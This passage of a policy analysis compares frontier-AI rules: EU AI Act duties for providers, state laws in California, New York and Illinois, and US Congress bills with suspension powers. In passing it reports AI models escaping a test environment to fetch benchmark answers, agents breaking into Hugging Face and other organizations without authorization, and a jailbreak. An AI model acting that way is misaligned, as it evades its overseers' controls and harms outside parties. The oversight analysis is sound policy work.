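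Someone would still have to apply, and if Moonshot refused, the law could make the first commercial host responsible. Seven providers were offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter soon after its weights came out, and each would want another to pay for the tests. It would be simpler for the government to test the model itself, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) supports a policy between banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

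Even if officials held Kimi K3.1 Pro to the same standard as American models, they could have less evidence to judge it by. An American developer can give officials its training records and explain a strange result, while a company hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro has only the weights. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Officials could demand a larger safety margin when the developer won't answer questions, whatever its nationality.

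Even a thorough approval would cover only the model that Moonshot chose to publish. Kimi K3 drew attention in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. If a stronger model did something similar inside Moonshot, American officials could not have required monitoring beforehand or ordered the company to stop. The Chinese government has those powers, but its rules for generative AI exempt unreleased models.

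## The EU AI Act: duties on provider and model

The EU AI Act applies the same rules to a general-purpose model placed on the EU market wherever its developer is based. The Act calls the developer a provider. A provider doesn't need a license, and no official has to approve a model before its release. But the provider has duties for each model, and it can meet some of them only by changing how the whole company works.

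### How a model comes under the rules

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, because it performs one narrow task. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

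Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It could designate a model like DeepSeek-R1, which fell below the threshold.

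A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. The notice must give the estimated compute and explain how the provider calculated it. Providers allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. Officials may therefore hear about a model months before customers do, but the provider doesn't have to wait for permission to start training.

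The provider can use evidence such as actual or forecast test scores to argue that its model doesn't belong in the class. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept that safeguards have made a powerful model safe enough to leave the class. This is sensible because safeguards can fail, as the jailbreak of Fable 5 showed.

However, the Commission doesn't treat the capabilities of the most advanced models as a fixed level, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. Suppose a model released in 2026 can help someone make a pathogen. By 2028 it may be far behind the frontier, and its provider could argue that it no longer belongs in the class, although it would be just as dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan had no good answer for such models either.

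### What the provider must do

*Article 53* sets out the duties of every provider (European Commission), and *Article 55* adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk (Future of Life Institute).

| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Every provider | Technical documents for officials, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
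| Article 54 | Providers outside the EU | A representative in the EU |
| Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Model evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave, measures to reduce systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the technical documents or the information for other companies, and they don't need a representative. They lose these exemptions if the model has systemic risk. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

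Most of these duties apply to each model separately, but a provider can often meet them once for all its models. Under the guidelines, it can write a single copyright policy, for example, but its technical documents must describe each model and stay up to date. Providers must assess systemic risks continuously, starting with the large training run that builds a model's general abilities, much earlier than approval at release would apply.

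### One framework and many reports

Much of the detail on how to assess a systemic risk is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice rather than the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that doesn't follow an approved code or a European standard must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

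The safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires two main documents. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, covers the company and describes how it identifies and measures risks, how much risk it will accept, who is responsible, and when it will run extra tests during a model's life. The company must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must review the framework at least once a year.

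The Model Report covers one model. It describes the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards, and gives the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must also describe what would make those reasons invalid. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, should receive the report by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to finish. The office doesn't have to approve the report, so customers may be using the model before officials have finished reading it.

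Suppose Alder sells three models in the EU. It has one framework and normally a separate report for each model. If it discovers that its hacking tests miss a class of attack, it should correct the framework and retest all three models. If only one model is good at hacking, it can change the safeguards and report for that model. The Code also allows a joint report when officials couldn't understand the assessment of one model without referring to another. A joint report would suit Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of two models that are dangerous only in combination.

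The European Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese developer was on that list. Meta refused to sign (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, July 2025). The Commission has since reported that most providers of the most advanced models had signed and were following the Code.

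### When internal use counts

Several passages of the Act bear on whether it covers a model that a company keeps in-house, and they are hard to reconcile. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the relevant articles. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 3(11), however, a company puts an AI system into service if it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.

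Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as being on the market if the company that developed it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

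The exception probably applies if Alder's Paris office uses a small unreleased model to sort meeting notes. It doesn't apply if the same model runs the service that Alder's customers pay for, because the process is then essential to a product. If the model has systemic risk, Alder can't use the exception even for meeting notes.

This reading would cover many of the internal models that worry safety researchers, but there are good arguments against it. Article 3(11) concerns use in the EU, and American developers do much of their internal work in the United States. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that an experimental model isn't a general-purpose model, and so can't be one with systemic risk. Recital 97 can help a court interpret the articles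 but can't override them.

Apollo Research identifies at least four interpretations of the Act that could cover internal use. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers it, while the Institute for Law & AI is less sure. The Commission told MLex that internal use such as OpenAI's testing "might" count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this wasn't enough for legal certainty.

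The Act's provision on real-world testing may not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, even though OpenAI's agents reached the real world. The Act defines such testing as something a company does to gather data outside a laboratory. That definition was not written for accidents, and OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act shouldn't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out of a controlled environment. A court could accept his argument because of the Act's purpose.

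The guidelines offer a more reliable basis for applying the Act to some internal models. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals would still count as Sol, just as R1 would count as the same model as V3, even if only OpenAI's staff could use it. The Act would also cover Internal Model 1 if OpenAI had made it from the same large training run as a model on the EU market. This argument fails if Internal Model 1 came from a separate run and OpenAI never meant to release it.

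### Whether the security duty protects the company

The security duty in Article 55 applies throughout a model's life, but it covers the rest of the company only where the security of the model and its infrastructure is at stake. In practice, that can include much of what the company does. The Code requires signatories to decide which attackers their defenses should stop, and these must include insiders. It provides for background checks on staff who could get access to unreleased weights, and for limits on how they use those weights.

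The Code's security protections can end while the provider still has secrets to lose. A provider must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, but it doesn't need to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for the weights, because a thief would gain little from them. But the provider may have trained the weaker model with a new method that would be valuable to a rival.

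If an engineer stole the files in the Google case today, with Gemini on the EU market, the Act's security duty might cover only some of them. The software that divides work among Google's chips is arguably part of Gemini's infrastructure, and Google would have to protect it from tampering. A chip drawing is harder to fit under the duty, because its theft would leave Gemini's weights and servers as secure as before. The Act's preamble lists algorithms among the things a provider can secure, but as a way to protect the model, so a training method that Google had not yet used in any model would probably be outside the duty.

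### What foreign providers and their customers must do

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an EU representative before placing a general-purpose AI model on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Article 54 requires the representative to resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, and to tell the AI Office why immediately. This gives officials a possible source of information inside the EU, although the representative may know only what the provider has chosen to share.

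Moonshot couldn't necessarily avoid the provider's duties by publishing its weights. The open-source exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk, and the guidelines also exclude licenses that require some commercial users to make a separate agreement. Kimi K3's license requires this of large hosting businesses, so the model probably wouldn't qualify even if it posed no systemic risk. If Moonshot uploads a model to Hugging Face for use in the EU, Moonshot is the provider, not Hugging Face.

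If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from where its model may be used, but a company still builds the model into a product and sells it there, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The rule is useful because it gives officials somebody they can reach. It is also demanding for the company, which may have to document training data it has never seen and assess risks without the developer's help, so many companies would sensibly choose another model.

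Companies that build on a model usually have much lighter duties. The accounting firm that builds an assistant on Alder's model doesn't become the model's provider unless it changes the model enough to cross the one-third threshold. Alder must tell the firm about the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements, and about the kinds and origins of its training data. This information should help the firm understand the model's abilities and limits well enough to meet its own obligations under the Act. The Act has separate rules for some AI products, depending on their use.

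Alder must make this information available without being asked, though it can protect its trade secrets. If Alder sends nothing useful, the firm can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Complaints are confidential but not anonymous, so a small firm that depends on Alder may hesitate to complain. The channel also accepts complaints about breaches of Article 55, so it could alert officials to security failures.

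The documentation duty doesn't require Alder to check who its customers are or watch for misuse, though a firm license could. Under the Code, Alder must consider how people use a model with systemic risk when it assesses the risks. The documentation duty also doesn't help a company that only buys the finished assistant, because Alder owes the documents to companies that intend to build the model into a system.

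### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to require information, obtain access to a model for testing, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It can use independent experts to examine a model and, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ask for the model's source code.

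*Article 93* also lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, said the AI Office could not restrict models and that fines were its strongest power. Article 93 contradicts his claim about restrictions. He is closer to right about fines, because the Commission relies on the provider to carry out the request and its main response to a refusal is a fine.

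Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. The US government obtained promises from Anthropic in June without publishing all the terms. The EU's procedure is better for commitments that should last, since both sides can know what the provider has agreed to do.

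The Commission also has rules for its own conduct. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since August 10 covers how providers must give access to models, how they can respond to preliminary findings, and when they can see the case file. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when it received Lutnick's letter, but the letter took effect much faster.

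So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The Commission didn't name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

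On September 11, after further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly mentioned the power to recall models "in extreme cases". This warning did not start a recall, but according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it was the first time the Commission had raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, in a separate incident from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.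 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests asked about outside evaluation, how providers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

These questions are about how a company works, much like those a licensing authority might ask. If the companies answer fully, the Commission may learn about weaknesses that no test of a released model would reveal. But it may lack the power to punish a failure in the testing of a model that the Act doesn't cover. Lawyers have already argued that the research exemption applies.

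Voluntary cooperation also continues. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra through an arrangement that took five months, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. That is a long wait for a test of hacking ability, since a rival model with similar abilities might appear in the meantime. The Commission could shorten the next wait by using its power to demand access, if it is willing to do so.

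### A company without a qualifying model

There is a fairly good case for the way the Act combines regulation of the developer with regulation of the model. Officials learn about large models before or during training. The provider must test each model and have a framework that covers its methods, responsibilities and security. The Commission can fine the company for poor conduct or seek the withdrawal of one model while the others stay on sale. The Act also treats foreign and European developers alike.

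But a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the EU market, or by using one in a way that counts as placing it there. If Alder trained its best model in California and sold it only in the United States and Japan, it would have no duties under these rules and would not need a framework, however much it spent on AI. The billion-dollar threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover Alder before it had a model to sell.

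This matters less for the largest American developers, which already have qualifying models in the EU, except in what they do with other models. OpenAI has a framework under the Code, but that doesn't clearly make Internal Model 1 subject to the EU's safety duties. The Code's rules on responsibility would make it hard for a provider to quietly abolish its safety committee, since someone has to oversee the risks of its released models, but they don't guarantee that the committee will look at every experiment.

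Lagodinsky thinks developers may need to reduce some risks before they formally launch a model, because danger begins when the technology becomes available. The EU could act on this without licensing developers. Once a provider has a model with systemic risk on the market, the safety and security duties could apply to every model it trains that is at least as capable, including models it intends to keep in-house. This would have covered Internal Model 1, which OpenAI described as more capable than Sol. The EU would still have little control over a foreign company that sold nothing there, but it would keep its authority over a provider already in its market even if the dangerous model was not for sale.

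## California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on a company once it starts training a model above 10^26 FLOP, and some of these duties cover models it never releases. New York and Illinois have adopted most of the same rules. Each also requires a large developer to make a filing before it may operate in the state. None of the three states lets an official refuse to approve a model.

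### Two triggers in SB 53

A company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue passes that mark in March 2027 therefore has only the lighter duties until January 2028.

The revenue can come from any source, so a carmaker that trained a frontier model would probably count as large. A startup that had raised $5 billion and spent it on chips, but sold only $100 million of services, would not. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover that startup because it measures spending on AI research.

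Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A hundred separate AI frauds of $20 million each would not count, although they would total $2 billion.

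### Which duties follow the company and which follow the model

| Duty in SB 53 | Who must comply | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | The company, for all its frontier models |
| Describe how it secures unreleased weights | Large developers | The company, as part of the framework |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | The company, for all its frontier models |
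| Publish basic facts at release, such as intended uses | Every frontier developer | Each new or substantially modified model |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large developers | Each new or substantially modified model |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Each incident involving a frontier model |
| Protect whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | The company, including its work on smaller models |

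The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer recognizes and responds to dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't set standards for any of these topics, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, but a developer must follow the methods it publishes.

This gives companies a reason to promise little. If Alder's framework commits it to hold back any model that helps novices make a pathogen, and a rival promises only to consider appropriate safeguards, Alder breaks the law by releasing such a model and the rival probably doesn't. Alder could apparently also loosen its framework, release the model and explain afterward, because it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. But its report at release would still have to summarize the test results, and outsiders might notice.

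The security duty also requires a company to describe its protections. A company that published a plan meeting only the second of RAND's five security levels, and carried it out, would comply. The duty covers only model weights, so it wouldn't apply to the chip designs and software that Ding took from Google.

The undefined word "extensively" limits only one of the framework's ten topics, the review of safeguards before a company decides to use a model internally. Another topic, managing catastrophic risk from internal use, has no such limit, so a company can't ignore a model merely because few of its researchers use it. Both topics cover only models above the compute threshold, which is a more serious limit because it excludes smaller research models even if they have strong hacking abilities.

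Whistleblower protection is wider in that it covers warnings about any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their training compute. A large developer must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation.

But the new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments narrowed it, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer outside the safety team must rely on California's older whistleblower law. Even a safety employee is protected only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. Someone at OpenAI who saw an agent using the internet without permission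 in May 2026 might not have been sure that it met either condition.

### New York's register of developers

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with the legislature to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

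New York's main addition to California's rules is a registration requirement for companies, though it is worded like a licensing law. Under the New York State Senate's text, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement mostly identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts for officials. Unlike Hadfield's proposed registry, which covers models, the act doesn't require companies to list theirs. It also gives officials no grounds to refuse a company that files a complete statement and pays.

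The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of any company the rule covers.

The choice of regulator may matter more than the register. New York's regulator is an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, the industry Ball and Ramakrishnan took as their model. The office can write rules to carry out the act and consider new reporting requirements, such as requiring companies to submit their frameworks or to provide more information after an incident. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no general power of this kind.

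New York's wording is also somewhat stricter. A framework must describe the company's practices "in detail", so officials could argue that a vague one breaks the law. A large developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, while in California it can set another reasonable schedule itself. But the amended act has no whistleblower section, although New York's general labor law may protect some employees.

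### What an Illinois audit examines

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2027, large developers must have a disclosure statement much like New York's and renew it every year. From January 1, 2028, they must also publish a framework and, every year, hire an independent auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a broader shift from companies' own accounts toward independent verification.

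Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries, and explains any material deviation. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority. The statute therefore supports the description in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) of an audit of developers' compliance, whereas Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to audits of frontier AI models.

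The auditor examines the company directly but its models only through the company's records. If Alder's framework promises a hacking test for every new model, the auditor has to find out whether Alder ran the test each time and whether its release reports summarized the results. The auditor doesn't have to test any model or decide whether Alder's test was a good one.

Such an audit could find the kind of gap that OpenAI had in July 2026, when its monitoring left out a class of tests. But the auditor would have to report the gap as a deviation only if OpenAI had promised to monitor those tests. Otherwise, the gap could come up only in the assessment of internal controls, if the auditor examined the monitoring closely enough to find it.

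The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If state officials ask for the report, the developer can still remove trade secrets and security details, which may make it hard for officials to judge whether the auditor was too lenient.

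| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 |
| Filing needed to operate | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
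| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

A developer can probably write one framework for all three states, since the ten topics are the same. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared rules as the foundation for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". A common standard would help companies less if the states added their own requirements, as Illinois has done with its audit.

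### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders can judge only part of the law's first year. They can read the frameworks and release reports that companies publish, but incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. The state doesn't have to publish its first anonymized information about incidents and whistleblower reports until January 1, 2027.

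The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The law's main contribution was to make a large developer liable for breaking its own promises.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to carry out the law. It discusses several choices California faces early on, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. These basic questions were still open more than a year after the law passed, so a company that writes a framework with little detail can still argue that nobody has told it how much the law requires.

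Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They mention no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 in their summary. One of the writers now works at the California office that receives the reports, another works at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the study, is now at OpenAI.

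The attack on Hugging Face supports their concern about incident reports, since SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, goes further, complaining that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information. This is an advocate's judgment rather than a measurement, but outsiders have little way to disprove it under a law that relies on developers' own accounts.

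The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, also reviewed the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

Newsom sought further AI safety measures in September. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. According to Moses, the order asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047.

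On November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. New legal duties could take a while, since California bills usually take effect the following January. An earlier start would require a two-thirds vote or some other special route.

Newsom also signed two laws on auditing in 2026, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 lets the state certify organizations that developers can voluntarily hire to audit them. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, such an audit is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029.

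### When a report is alarming

None of the three laws would let officials stop Alder from releasing a new model, even if Alder reported that the model gives novices a great deal of help in making a pathogen and that it considers the model's filters weak. California's attorney general could seek a penalty if Alder had misled the public or broken its own framework. If Alder had been honest and its framework was permissive enough to allow the release, the state would need to use some other law to act.

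Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that officials need authority to act quickly if they learn that a catastrophe is about to happen, and that SB 53 doesn't provide it. In Illinois, a bad audit may give the attorney general evidence for a penalty, but SB 315 doesn't let the state suspend the model or the company's registration.

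The penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3 percent would be at least $15 million for the same company. Several violations could add up, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. But neither does much to deter a company that expects a new model to earn billions.

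Smaller developers with capable models face even less risk of a penalty. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue doesn't have to publish whether its model can help someone make a weapon. It must report critical incidents, but SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law without risking a fine under it. New York and Illinois limit their main penalties in the same way. A company whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP, as most fine-tuned models do, has no duties under any of the three acts.

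California could narrow this gap. By January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria favor simple figures such as compute and revenue over capability tests, so any new definitions may well leave out cheap but dangerous models.

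### Disclosure instead of permission

California chose disclosure deliberately. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 as too burdensome and then convened a group of experts, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. State Senator Scott Wiener cited that approach when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

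The case for this choice is that officials didn't know enough to set good standards. A licensing law written in 2024 might have required tests that soon became useless, while a disclosure law produces evidence that can inform better rules later. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law leaves room for experimentation and gives the state data on emerging risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports make the law a continuous process instead of a single compliance check.

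This is a good argument against fixing detailed safety standards too early, but it doesn't justify leaving out an emergency power. A state can let officials pause a release for two weeks without knowing in advance which tests will matter. Expert advice was also not the only influence on the final law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the technology industry lobbied against stricter terms and that the bill lost safety and liability provisions.

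The argument also depends on the state getting the evidence and acting on it. Newsom's September order shows that officials can move beyond disclosure after serious incidents. If California creates a power to halt a model, officials will be able to compare the developer's conduct with its frameworks and release reports, which they would have lacked under a licensing law in 2024. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to report many of the near misses that would help officials decide when to use that power.

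## Bills in the US Congress

The three state laws give officials no way to stop a dangerous model. Several proposals in Congress would let federal officials do so, but the proposals differ on when officials could act and whether a judge must approve first. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

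### A federal test that nobody can fail

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed federal testing in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Anyone who develops or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over materials on request, including code, training data and weights. The Department would run classified tests, try to get around the model's safeguards and report the risks to the developer. Nobody could release a model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

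The ban on release applies only to a developer that won't take part or withholds materials, so the bill only resembles model approval. Officials could stop such a developer from releasing even a harmless model. If the developer cooperates, the Secretary of Energy has no power to hold back a dangerous model, even one that does badly in the tests. The text also doesn't clearly require the tests to finish before release.

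The bill's stated purpose is to collect evidence for Congress. Within 360 days the Secretary would recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, and the program would end after seven years. That was a reasonable plan in 2025, but a test whose result officials can't act on is harder to defend after the incidents of 2026.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. But the leaders had set no timetable for that vote, or for rival bills that would require a kill switch or ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A much longer draft bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes a program of the same name.

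### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would let an official stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. The bill would sort developers into tiers by size, and each tier would have its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each model at release, and incident reports |
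| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | A safety framework, a yearly audit, registration and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending thresholds resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's, but they apply only to companies that have already met the compute threshold. They would still cover a startup that spends $5 billion on chips and sells $100 million of services, which California's revenue test would miss.

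In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors call the report due at release a model card. The card must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions and the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, examines whether the company follows its own framework.

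A very large developer's verifier has the harder job of deciding whether the company's safety practices are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they reduce risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The company then has 14 days to describe its corrections, but the bill sets no clear penalty if the verifier finds them inadequate. Commerce would license the verifiers and could revoke their licenses, while developers would only have to register.

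The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must be about as large as California's law requires. An order could be partial, for example forbidding a company to publish a model's weights but letting customers keep using the model through an API.

An order also covers versions made by fine-tuning or merging, and later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. So a company couldn't avoid the order by retraining a model and renaming it, as it might have tried under the June license requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it wouldn't apply to an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights.

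A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary must give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

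After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models and pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The July text requires a framework to cover the security of weights, incident response and the decision to use a model internally, but it doesn't mention isolating a model during tests. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. Trahan has since published a revised version.

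### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

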